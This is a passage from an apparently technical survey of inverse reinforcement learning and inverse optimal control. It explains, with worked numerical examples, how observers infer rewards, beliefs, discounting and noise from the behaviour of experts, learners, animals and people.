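The observer can also make no assumption about how the agent plans, except that it doesn't do too badly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim et al., 2026) uses data from several imperfect agents, called demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the observer sets a limit ε on how far its behaviour can fall short of the best possible under the true reward. The observer then keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. The limits are linear constraints, so in small environments the search is a linear program.

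The limit ε on the agent's shortfall acts as a normative assumption, and the two-cell track shows how much depends on it. Let the agent start in the left-hand cell and always move right, with γ = 0.9. Let r1 and r2 be the rewards of the left-hand and right-hand cells, nonnegative and adding up to 1, and scale all totals by 1 - γ so that they also lie between 0 and 1. If r1 is larger than r2, the agent should have stayed in the left-hand cell, and its shortfall is 0.9·(r1 - r2). With ε = 0, r1 can be at most 0.5, and with ε = 0.1, at most 0.56. With ε = 0.9, every reward is allowed, including one under which the agent likes only the cell it always leaves.

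Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the remaining rewards can be from making the best policy optimal. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best policy. The second doesn't require any good demonstrators, as long as the different demonstrators together rule out every badly wrong reward.

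The test of the second case used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and otherwise walked. Maximum entropy, which tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, had trouble because almost all of them walked past any given portal. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short of the optimum under the recovered reward.

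| | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on mistakes | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

They also trained a language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems, using up to five demonstrators, each limited to one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct solution higher than a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

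The guarantees require limits that don't exclude the true reward, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the result performs on other data. To choose one reward from the set, they pick the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse. Both steps need a judgement about what counts as good performance, which the demonstrations don't provide.

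### When the behaviour model is almost right

Skalse and Abate analyse how wrong the inferred reward can be when the observer's model of the agent is close to the truth. Let g be the rule the agent uses to turn a reward into a policy, and f the rule the observer assumes. If the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to this mismatch if every such R′ is equivalent to R. They also require that f can produce every policy that g can, and that the observer would infer a reward equivalent to the true one if the agent did use f.

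Two standards of equivalence apply here. The weaker requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The Boltzmann model in the table is the noise model from the Bayesian approach, and it gives the agent no bonus for acting randomly.

| Observer's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
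|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | A wrong temperature |

Assuming the wrong temperature is harmless if the sign is right, because the error only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. If the sign is wrong, the inferred reward is reversed, just as it is when the observer mistakes an agent that minimises its reward for one that maximises it.

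An observer who mistakes an entropy-regularised agent for a Boltzmann one can infer the opposite of its true preference. Suppose an agent can end the run immediately for a reward of 1, or enter a room with ten doors that all lead to nothing, with no discounting and a temperature of 1. The entropy-regularised agent gets a bonus of log 10, or about 2.3, for choosing randomly among the doors, so it enters the room 79% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that entering the room is better by 1.3, although leaving actually earns 1 more.

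### Small errors in the discount factor and the dynamics

A model that is only approximately right may not yield an exactly equivalent reward, so Skalse and Abate also measure how different two rewards are. They remove potential shaping and other differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, scale both rewards to the same size, and compute the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rankings agree and 1 if they are opposite. They prove that an error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. This holds for all three models, and for any others that potential shaping leaves unchanged, unless actions make no difference in the environment.

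For example, suppose an agent can go straight to its destination for a reward of 1 or take a two-leg detour for no reward. The agent uses a discount factor of 0.90 and goes straight, but the observer assumes 0.89. The observer may then infer rewards of 1 for the direct route, -890 for the first leg of the detour and 1,000 for the second. Under the assumed discount factor, the detour is worth -890 + 890 = 0, so these rewards explain why the agent goes straight. Under the agent's actual discount factor, the detour is worth -890 + 900 = 10, so an agent maximising the inferred rewards would take the detour.

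If the observer uses this reward with the wrong discount factor in the same environment, the two mistakes cancel and the predictions are right. In the example, overturning a preference of 1 also takes rewards of about a thousand. If the observer can infer the size of that preference from a noisy agent's choices and knows that no reward is larger than 1, the same mistake shifts the comparison by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can avoid the problem. For example, if only one transition carries a reward, potential shaping can't turn one candidate into another. But this helps only if the true reward meets the restriction.

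Errors in the observer's model of the dynamics have the same effect. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid that has no edges. In a milder version of their example, the observer believes that the agent slips diagonally on one move in fifty, equally often to each side, but in reality it never slips. The agent likes moving right and always does. The observer may infer a reward of -1 for moving straight right and 99 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Under the observer's model, trying to move right earns 0.98·(-1) + 0.02·99 = 1 on average and trying to move left earns -1, so the inferred reward is consistent with the agent's behaviour. In reality the agent never moves diagonally, so moving right earns -1 and moving left earns 1. An agent that maximised the inferred reward would therefore move left.

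Even if the model is exact, a small error in the measured policy can produce the largest possible distance between the inferred and true rewards. An agent that goes right 50.1% of the time prefers right, but an observer who estimates 49.9% infers the opposite. The distance overstates the effect of this error because it scales both rewards to the same size, which makes a faint preference count as much as a strong one. An agent that is almost indifferent loses very little when the observer gets its preference wrong.

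These results are all worst cases. The proofs show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but not that an estimator will return it. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong behaviour models can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

### Agents that change their minds

So far every agent has discounted rewards exponentially, by the same factor for each step of delay. Experiments suggest that people and other animals come closer to hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what an observer can infer about such agents.

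In their example, an agent with k = 1 can buy a gym membership for a reward of -1, then exercise for -16, and then enjoy the benefits for 30. It can also go home for 0, either at the start or after buying. At the start, the whole plan is worth -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

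The agent's behaviour depends on how it deals with its change of mind. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it does not buy the membership. With exponential discounting, all three types would follow an optimal policy.

The naive agent would mislead an observer who assumes exponential discounting. With the true rewards, paying for a membership and going straight home isn't optimal under any exponential discount factor. If going home is worth zero, the observer has to conclude that the agent doesn't mind buying memberships, or even enjoys it.

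Suppose instead that the observer knows the agent's type, temperature and discount function. Skalse and Abate prove that in environments where every run ends within a fixed number of steps, a noisy naive or sophisticated agent's policy determines the reward up to a generalised form of potential shaping. One number per state remains free, as with exponential discounting. But the choice of these numbers now affects what would be best for the agent as judged by exponential discounting, a standard that someone who cares about its long-term interests might use.

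The gym makes this concrete. The following two rewards produce exactly the same behaviour in a noisy naive agent:

| | True reward | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | -1 | 14 |
| Exercise | -16 | -46 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | -30 |
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, buying is better by 1 at the start, and going home is better by 1 at the gym. But with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, the full plan is worth 8.9 under the true reward and -3.1 under the alternative. An adviser who used this discount factor would therefore recommend exercising under the true reward and staying away from the gym under the alternative. The adviser could not find out which recommendation is right by watching the agent in this environment, however long they watched.

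Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment of this kind, unless the agent's discounting over the first step matches the exponential factor, which would be 0.5 here. Even then, the problem still occurs in some environments if the two ways of discounting differ at longer delays. The same ambiguity arises for resolute agents, although Skalse and Abate don't characterise exactly which rewards fit these agents' behaviour. They also leave open what happens when the observer assumes the wrong discount function for an agent of any of these types.

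## Estimating beliefs, discounting and noise together with the objective

A forager walks past a food box without opening it. It may care little for the food, or it may expect the box to be empty. Suppose the food is worth r to the animal, the animal thinks the box is full with probability b, and pressing the button that opens it costs 0.3. If the animal looks only one step ahead and chooses with a temperature of 0.2, its log odds of pressing are

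(b·r - 0.3)/0.2

An animal that values the food at r = 1 and expects it with probability b = 0.2 presses 38% of the time. An animal with r = 0.25 and b = 0.8 presses just as often, because only the product b·r affects the choice. If the observer replaces the door with glass so that both animals can see the food, b becomes 1 for both, and the first animal then presses 97% of the time and the second 44%.

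Mistakes about the agent's discount factor or its view of the dynamics can badly distort the inferred reward. An observer who knows the form of the agent's planner, but not its settings, can estimate these settings along with the reward. The observer puts all the hidden quantities in one list θ: reward weights, beliefs, discount factor and temperature. The best estimate is the list that makes the recorded actions most probable, which is the one that maximises

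log L(θ) = Σ log π(a | b; θ)

The sum runs over the recorded moments, where a is the agent's action and b is its belief at each moment. The reward is one of several things that affect these probabilities.

### What trades off against what

Maximum likelihood can't choose between two lists that give every action the same probability. These are the most common cases:

| Trade-off | Two explanations of the same behaviour | Data that separate them |
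|---|---|---|
| Temperature against reward scale | Rewards of about 1 and a temperature of 0.2, or rewards of about 10 and a temperature of 2 | A bonus of known size for one option |
| Discount factor against reward | Food three steps away is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.79, or it is worth 0.69 and the factor is 0.9 | The same food at another distance |
| Belief against reward | The food is worth 1 and expected one time in five, or worth 0.25 and expected four times in five | A cue that changes what the agent expects but not what it likes |
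| Motor noise against effort cost | The agent moves gently because pushing is tiring, or because hard pushes go astray | The scatter of repeated movements |

In a single choice, adding a bonus of m to one option raises the log odds of choosing that option by m divided by the temperature. If one extra unit of food raises the log odds by 5, the temperature is 0.2 units of food. The observer can then express all the rewards in units of food, but can't compare them between two animals, since a unit of food may be worth more to one than to the other.

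In the second row, both agents would accept an immediate 0.5 in place of the distant food. If the observer moves the food to six steps away, it is worth 0.25 to the first agent and 0.36 to the second, so the second is more willing to walk. This test works only if walking takes no effort, because otherwise the longer distance changes the effort as well as the delay, and the observer has another unknown to estimate.

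### Inverse rational control

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) estimate an animal's beliefs and preferences together. They assume that the animal acts optimally according to its own, possibly mistaken, model of the world. This assumption rules out a planner that minimises its reward, a possibility that observations of behaviour alone could not exclude.

Their task has two food boxes and a resting place between them. Food appears in each box and disappears again at random. The colour on a box hints at whether there is food inside, but unreliably. The agent can press a button to open the box where it is, move, or do nothing. It knows how the task works but may have the wrong numbers in mind, such as how often food appears. The observer sees the colours, the actions and the food obtained, and infers the rest in five steps:

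1. Guess a value for every parameter: the rates at which the agent thinks food comes and goes, how far it trusts the colours, what each action costs it, how much it likes to rest, and its temperature.
2. Work out what an agent with these parameters would believe at each moment. It applies Bayes' rule to the colours, using its own rates, and sets its belief to zero after opening a box, because it has either eaten the food or found none.
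3. Solve the forward problem for this agent. The Bellman equation is the usual one, with the agent's beliefs as part of the state.
4. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are under the resulting policy.
5. Change the parameters to make the actions more probable, and repeat.

Wu and colleagues divide the beliefs into a limited number of levels and let them drift slightly at random, so the observer never knows exactly what the agent believes. They therefore use expectation-maximisation, which repeatedly computes the probability of each sequence of beliefs under the current parameters and then adjusts the parameters given those probabilities. This never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum.

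To test the method, they simulated an agent with false beliefs. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.20 and 0.10. If it ignores the colours, its belief that food has returned is 0.20 one step after it empties the box and 0.55 after five steps, when the true probabilities are 0.15 and 0.50. Its belief levels off at 0.67, while the true probability levels off at 0.75, so the agent overestimates the chance of food at first and underestimates it later. It also treated the colours as more reliable than they were. The rewards were 1 for food, −0.3 for pressing the button, −0.2 for each move and 0.2 for resting in the middle, and the temperature was 0.2.

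From 5,000 time points, Wu and colleagues' method recovered parameters close to the true ones, and the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the agent's actual beliefs. They show this in plots for one typical data set but give no error figures. The remaining errors were systematic. The fitted agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the simulated agent did, and a higher penalty for pressing the button offset this difference.

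The short-sighted forager shows why these errors go together. Compare two such animals, with no colours to guide them:

| | First animal | Second animal |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate of appearance | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Assumed rate of disappearance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Cost of pressing | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Temperature | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The second animal's belief is 1.2 times the first's, however long they have waited since emptying the box. Its cost and temperature are also 1.2 times as high, so both animals have the same log odds of pressing. Colours make their behaviour differ, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of food and not its probability. Suppose the first animal's belief is 0.5 and the second's is 0.6, so that both press 73% of the time. A colour that makes the odds of food five times higher raises the beliefs to 0.83 and 0.88, and the first animal now presses 94% of the time and the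 second 90%. A difference this small takes many observations to detect, and Wu and colleagues also attribute their errors to limited data.

They then simulated a new agent with the fitted parameters. It chose actions about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited about as long between presses. This is a useful check on the fit but only weak evidence that the parameters are correct, because agents with different beliefs and costs can behave almost identically.

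### Private sensations and continuous movement

In the two-box test, the observer saw the same colours as the agent. But an animal's senses add noise that the observer cannot record. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* extends the method to this case, and to tasks in which the agent's position and actions vary continuously.

In the firefly task, a target appears briefly somewhere on the ground of a virtual world. The agent steers towards it by controlling its forward speed and rate of turn, and gets a reward if it stops close enough. The agent can judge how fast it is moving from the ground texture, with some error, but has no landmarks, so it must add up its own movements to estimate where it is relative to the target.

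Solving the forward problem from scratch for every guess of the parameters θ would take too long, so the researchers train one pair of neural networks on many versions of the task, with θ as an extra input. One network outputs the action and the other estimates its value. After training, the observer can get a nearly optimal policy for any θ in the training range. A Kalman filter adapted to nonlinear motion computes the agent's beliefs.

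The observer then samples 50 sequences of sensations that the agent might have had on the recorded path, works out the beliefs that each would have produced, and averages over them. The only terms that depend on the agent's parameters are the probability of the sensations and the probability of the actions given the beliefs. The observer adjusts θ to increase their sum, draws new samples and repeats.

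With 500 simulated trajectories of 5 to 15 steps each, the estimates lay close to the true values in the published plots. With fewer trajectories, the likelihood surface was rougher and its peak was further from the true values. The paper describes 500 as a realistic number, since animals repeat the task hundreds of times. In both tests, however, the simulated agent belonged to the family of agents the observer searched. The tests therefore show that the estimation works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show whether animals meet those assumptions.

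### Effort and noise in human movement

Researchers who study human movement face a similar problem. Their standard model is a linear-quadratic controller that acts on an estimate of the state because the senses are noisy. Both motor and sensory noise grow with the signal, so stronger muscle commands are less accurate and larger stimuli are harder to judge precisely.

If the noise had a constant size, separating it from the costs would be easier. The average path would then depend only on the costs, and the noise would affect only the scatter around it. When noise grows with the command, a person who knows this has a reason to move gently even if effort costs nothing. Suppose the hand is a distance x from the target and makes a single movement u, which lands at x + u·(1 + σε), where ε is random with mean 0 and variance 1. The person minimises the expected squared distance from the target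 plus r·u². The best movement is

u = -x/(1 + r + σ²)

The effort cost r and the noise σ² affect the average length of this movement only through their sum. A person with r = 0.25 and no noise covers 80% of the distance, and a person with r = 0 and σ = 0.5 covers the same 80% on average. The first person lands on the same spot every time, while the second person's landing points have a standard deviation of 40% of the original distance. The observer therefore needs many repetitions of the same movement to tell effort cost from noise.

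Karg, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models*, estimate both the costs and the noise from the mean and variance of the hand's position and velocity. Their algorithm searches for the best cost weights with the noise levels fixed, then for the best noise levels with the weights fixed, and repeats this with finer grids. They tested it on simulated reaching movements in two dimensions, using the exact mean and variance that infinitely many repetitions would give. Where the table shows two errors, they belong to the two directions of movement:

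| | Constant noise | Noise that grows with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | at least 99.8% | at least 96.5% |
| Error in motor noise | 3% | 3% |
| Error in effort cost | 4% and 65% | 41% and 41% |
| Error in cost of final velocity | 7% and 58% | 394% and 98% |
| Error in sensory noise | 3% to 2,220% | 14% to 68,400% |

The large cost errors in the first column arise because, with constant noise, the two directions are independent, so behaviour doesn't determine their relative weight. Within the second direction, the estimated costs of final position, final velocity and effort were in the right proportions to within 5%. Signal-dependent noise links the directions, because a push in one also adds random variation to the hand's movement in the other. With this noise, the two costs of final position were estimated in the right ratio, but other weights had large errors.

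Karg and colleagues attribute the errors in the estimated sensory noise to the person's own filtering. The brain smooths out noisy sensations before acting on them, so the exact amount of sensory noise has little effect on the hand's movement. Motor noise affects the hand directly, and the algorithm recovered it well. Since the fitted models matched the observable movements almost perfectly despite such errors, a good fit is poor evidence that the cost weights are correct.

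An observer who already knows the noise can do much better. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, take the noise levels as given, because movement researchers often have good measurements of them and know least about the cost function. Their observer calculates the probability of each whole trajectory while tracking what the agent probably believes about its own hand. Signal-dependent noise makes the exact distribution intractable, so at every step they replace it with a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

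They simulated 100 reaching movements at a time and estimated the costs of effort, final velocity and final acceleration. The typical error was 0.02 to 0.03 on a logarithmic scale, or a few per cent. When they left signal-dependent noise out of the observer's model, the average error rose from 0.03 to 1.77, so the estimates were off by a factor of more than five. Assuming constant noise with the correct average size still gave an error of 0.70, or a factor of at least two. A mistake about the noise can therefore distort the estimated objective, even when the observer has no interest in the noise.

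Schultheis and colleagues also applied the method to real recordings of a rhesus monkey reaching for targets. The fitted model produced movements that looked much like the monkey's. But nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so we can't check how accurate the estimates are.

### What economists assume about discounting

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the economists' models with those of machine learning and point out that an agent's choice probabilities contain far fewer numbers than its rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. For the agent with two places and two buttons, the unknowns are now the four rewards, four beliefs about where each button leads from each place, and a discount factor, but the film still gives only two numbers.

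Rust's nested fixed point method has the same structure as inverse rational control. An outer loop tries different parameters, and an inner loop solves the agent's problem for each. In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a shortcut, which is to estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data and then use them to calculate the values by solving linear equations. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer needs to solve these equations only once. However, the shortcut normally relies on transition probabilities estimated from the same data, so it assumes that the agent's beliefs are true.

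Even when the beliefs are known, the discount factor cannot be determined from the choices alone, because for any discount factor below 1, some reward explains the observed choices perfectly. Many economists therefore assume a plausible value such as 0.95. Others look for an exclusion restriction, which is a variable that changes the agent's future prospects but not its present reward. The distance to the food is such a variable if walking does not itself lower the reward.

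Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give an example from American drug insurance. In the data, patients paid 25% of the price of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full price from there up to $5,726. A patient who looks ahead and is close to $2,510 late in the year starts to economise before reaching it, while one who ignores the future changes nothing until the price goes up. The restriction is that a given purchase is worth the same to the patient at two levels of spending below $2,510, so any difference in how often patients buy at these levels reflects their concern for the future.

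Abbring and Daljord prove that this generally only narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, leaving aside values very close to 1. Many applied studies have assumed that it determines the discount factor. The observed response is the discount factor multiplied by the difference in future value, and that difference also depends on the discount factor. In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, the log odds of an action differ by 0.04 between the two states. As the discount factor increases from 0, the predicted difference in log odds rises to about 0.07 and then falls. It equals 0.04 at a discount factor of 0.34 and again at 0.95, so the agent may give little weight to a large difference in future value or a lot of weight to a small one.

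When several discount factors satisfy one exclusion restriction, a second restriction can rule out the wrong ones, because the true discount factor must satisfy both. If choosing a certain reference action for the next ρ steps would erase the effect of the present choice on the state, at most ρ discount factors fit. If one such action is enough, as when a firm replaces a machine, the discount factor is unique. All these results require the observer to know the reward of the reference action, at least up to a constant.

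An exclusion restriction can also be wrong, and the observer can sometimes detect this from the data. The model can fit any set of choice probabilities without such a restriction, but once one is imposed, there may be no discount factor that fits. The observer then knows that some assumption is false. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that applied studies usually add further assumptions, such as a particular formula for the payoff.

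An observer needs more data to estimate discounting when agents change their minds as rewards get closer. A common model of this present bias has two discount factors, β, which applies once to all future rewards, and δ, which applies for each step of delay. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the observer needs at least two exclusion restrictions to identify both factors.

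### What economists assume about beliefs

Observers usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, so they can estimate those beliefs by counting how often each outcome occurs. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. Under it, the simulated forager could not have been wrong about how often food appears, and the observer would have had to attribute its early presses to a low cost of pressing or a taste for food.

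If the observer knows the reward instead, they can use the same equations to infer the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. From where the players serve at different scores, they infer how the players think each direction affects their chances. They also restrict the form that the beliefs can take, because too many different beliefs would be consistent with the choices alone.

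When neither the reward nor the beliefs are known, exclusion restrictions can help again. In 2021, An, Hu and Xiao studied agents whose beliefs about transitions may be wrong. According to *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), such restrictions, together with sufficient variation in the choice probabilities, can be enough to recover both preferences and beliefs. The same principle applies to the forager's colours, which change what it expects to find but not how much it likes the food. But a colour helps only if the observer knows or can estimate how the animal interprets it, and an animal new to the task may still be learning what the colours mean.

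## Inferring the objective of an agent that is still learning

Suppose the observer measures the cart pusher's gains on the first day of practice and finds that they are (1, 1). The pusher has the usual cost, x1² + 2·x2² + u², and will eventually reach the gains (1, 2), but for now the cart overshoots the mark. An observer who assumes the pusher is an expert finds that the gains (1, 1) are optimal for x1² - x2² + u² and concludes that the pusher enjoys speed, when in fact the pusher dislikes speed and hasn't yet learned to avoid it.

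Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured how harmful this mistake is. They simulated agents on a slippery five-by-five grid with a hole and two places that each carried a whole-number reward from 0 to 4, giving 25 possible combinations, each with a prior probability of 4%. The agents updated a table of estimated action values after each run, starting from zero, and chose actions with a probability that rose exponentially with their estimated value. After 181 runs, an observer who assumed a fixed policy gave the true combination a probability barely above 4%, and the earliest runs misled this observer the most. Mistaking an expert for a learner was about as harmful. An observer who knew that the agent was learning, but was wrong about the details of its learning rule, did well in most cases.

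### What a change of behaviour reveals

A film of a learner can also contain information that a film of an expert lacks. Suppose a forager can open a left-hand box with food worth 1 or a right-hand box with food worth 0.4. It chooses with a temperature of 0.2, looks only one step ahead, and expects nothing from a box until it has opened it. If it opens the right-hand box first, it then picks that box 88% of the time until it tries the left-hand box, which it picks 95% of the time from then on. A film of an expert would show only the 95% figure, from which an observer can infer that the left-hand food is worth 0.6 more than the right-hand food. From the 88% figure, the observer can also infer that the right-hand food is worth 0.4 more than the forager expects from an unopened box, and so learn both values relative to the forager's starting estimate. But the first phase lasts only about eight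 choices on average, so one film gives only a rough estimate of the 88% figure.

Giles and Chan describe a case where an expert's behaviour reveals nothing about which fruit it prefers. A machine has one button for an apple and another for a banana, but half the time it delivers the wrong fruit. An expert knows that the buttons make no difference and presses them at random. A beginner who gets a fruit it likes tends to press the same button again, and otherwise tends to switch. If the observer sees which fruit came out, the second press is evidence of what the beginner likes.

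They also built an environment with four possible rewards that differed only by potential shaping, so an expert would behave identically under all four. The observer could identify the true reward with near certainty by watching a learner with a temperature of 0.2. This works because shaping changes the learner's value estimates for actions it has already tried, while its estimates for untried actions stay at zero. But learners aren't always more informative than experts. On the slippery grid, they revealed more at a temperature of 0.5 and less at 0.1.

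### Two successive policies

To use such changes, the observer needs a model of how the agent improves. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the agent evaluates its current policy π1 exactly and then moves to a better policy π2. The value of an action under π1, including the bonus for randomness, satisfies

Q1(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·Σ π1(a′ | s′)·[Q1(s′, a′) - β·log π1(a′ | s′)]

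where β is the temperature. The new policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q1(s, a)/β). This step is called a soft policy improvement.

The observer can run the step backwards. Taking the logarithm of the new policy shows that β·log π2(a | s) equals Q1(s, a) minus some number that depends only on the state. Potential shaping changes Q1 in just this way, so β·log π2 is the exact action value for a shaped version of the reward. Putting it into the equation for Q1 and solving for the reward gives

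r̄(s, a) = β·log π2(a | s) + βγ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·D(s′)

D(s′) = Σ π1(a′ | s′)·log(π1(a′ | s′)/π2(a′ | s′))

D measures how much the policy changed in state s′. If the agent has stopped improving, D is zero and the formula returns the log-probabilities, one of the rewards that explain an expert's behaviour.

In this example, the agent with the "stay" and "switch" buttons has γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and gets a reward of 1 for staying in A and 0 otherwise. It starts by pressing the buttons at random. After one policy improvement, it presses "stay" 81% of the time in A and 39% in B. Under its final policy, it will press "stay" 84% of the time in A and 33% in B. The table shows what the observer infers after the first improvement, using the shaping that sets both rewards in B to zero.

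| | True reward | Treating the agent as an expert | Using the improvement step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Switch from A | 0 | -0.22 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent still spends more time in B than an expert would. The second column attributes this to a penalty of 0.22 for being in A, but no such penalty exists.

Watching more policy improvements doesn't remove the shaping. This agent evaluates its policy exactly, so shaping adds the same number to the value of every action in a state and never affects the next policy. The difference showed up in Giles and Chan's learners only because their estimates were incomplete.

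Jacq and colleagues tested the formula on a grid where the best possible score was 5.68. The learner scored -19.7 with its first policy and 0.72 after one improvement. They recovered a reward from these two policies, and an agent trained on that reward scored 5.68.

That observer knew both policies exactly. With recordings, the observer first has to estimate each policy from the actions, and then searches for a single reward that explains all the improvements, allowing a separate shaping term for each. Jacq and colleagues gave the observer 1,000 state-action pairs per policy and the wrong temperature, 0.7 instead of 0.3, which by itself only rescales the recovered reward. They also tried learners that improved in other ways:

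| How the learner improved | Improvements | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the optimum | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in every case but Q-learning, where the difference was within the spread between runs.

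Jacq and colleagues then used four simulated robots, scoring the learner's first observed policy as 0 and its last as 1. The observer started from a copy of the last policy and kept training with the recovered reward. It scored 1.54 on a reaching arm, 1.40 and 1.53 on two running robots, and -0.99 on a hopping one. A perfect copy of the last policy would score 1, so in the three successful cases training with the recovered reward improved on the recorded behaviour. This doesn't show that the recovered reward matched the true one, because the researchers had stopped the learner early and many rewards could have led to further progress. They suspect that the hopper failed because it often falls over early in training, and the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

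In *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi extend the approach to several agents that learn while interacting, without assuming that the agents have reached an equilibrium. They report a high correlation between the recovered and true rewards.

### Following the gradient

Many learning algorithms, and perhaps people, improve by small steps. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the agent's policy has adjustable parameters θ and that each step moves them in the direction that increases the total reward fastest. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights ω, the step is

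θ(t+1) - θ(t) = α·M·ω

Here α is the learning rate, and each entry of the matrix M is the rate at which the expected total of one feature changes with one parameter. M depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so the observer can calculate or estimate it. If the observer also knows α, the weights are the only unknowns.

The cart makes this concrete. Its parameters are the two gains. For a run that starts at rest one unit from the mark, the totals of squared distance, squared speed and squared force are

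distance: 1/(2·k2) + k2/(2·k1)

speed: k1/(2·k2)

effort: k1²/(2·k2)

At gains (1, 1), a small increase in k1 changes these totals at rates of -0.5, 0.5 and 1, and a small increase in k2 changes them at rates of 0, -0.5 and -0.5. So M = [-0.5 0.5 1; 0 -0.5 -0.5]. With the weights 1, 2 and 1, the cost rises at a rate of 1.5 with k1 and falls at a rate of 1.5 with k2. To lower the cost, the pusher moves to gains (0.85, 1.15), using a learning rate of 0.1.

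The observer sees this change and writes w1, w2 and w3 for the three weights multiplied by the learning rate:

-0.5·w1 + 0.5·w2 + w3 = 0.15

0.5·w2 + 0.5·w3 = 0.15

Two equations can't determine three unknowns, but the next step, to about (0.77, 1.22), gives two more equations. The solution is w = (0.1, 0.2, 0.1). The observer has found that the pusher's objective penalises speed twice as much as distance or effort, even though the gains at this point still suggest that it rewards speed.

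However, the steps determine only the product of the learning rate and each weight. A pusher with weights 1, 2 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 takes the same steps as one with weights 10, 20 and 10 and a rate of 0.01. If the observer knows the learning rate from another source, they can also infer the scale of the cost from the steps, which they could not do from a film of an expert.

Even then, the weight c on the product of position and velocity can't be inferred. The product's total doesn't depend on the gains, so its column in M is zero and c has no effect on how the pusher learns.

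With many steps and noisy data, the observer chooses the weights by least squares:

ω = (Σ α²·MᵀM)⁻¹·Σ α·Mᵀ·(θ(t+1) - θ(t))

where the sums run over the observed steps, each with its own α and M. The inverse exists only if the steps together reveal the effect of every weight. If the learning rates are unknown and may vary, Ramponi and colleagues alternate between two calculations, finding the best weights for the current rates and then the best rate for each step given those weights. This can recover the ratios of the weights and of the rates, but the overall scale remains arbitrary, and they normalise the weights before comparing them with the true ones. They also require every rate to be positive. Without that assumption, opposite weights and an agent that always makes things worse would fit equally well.

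Ramponi and colleagues bound the error in the weights when the observer estimates M from recorded runs. The bound is a sum of two terms. One shrinks as the observer sees more learning steps, and the other shrinks only with more runs per policy. In their grid test, with five regions worth -3, -1, -5, 7 and 0, a single learning step was enough if the observer had an accurate estimate of M. With only five runs of 20 moves per policy, the observer needed several steps, but the second term seemed to matter little.

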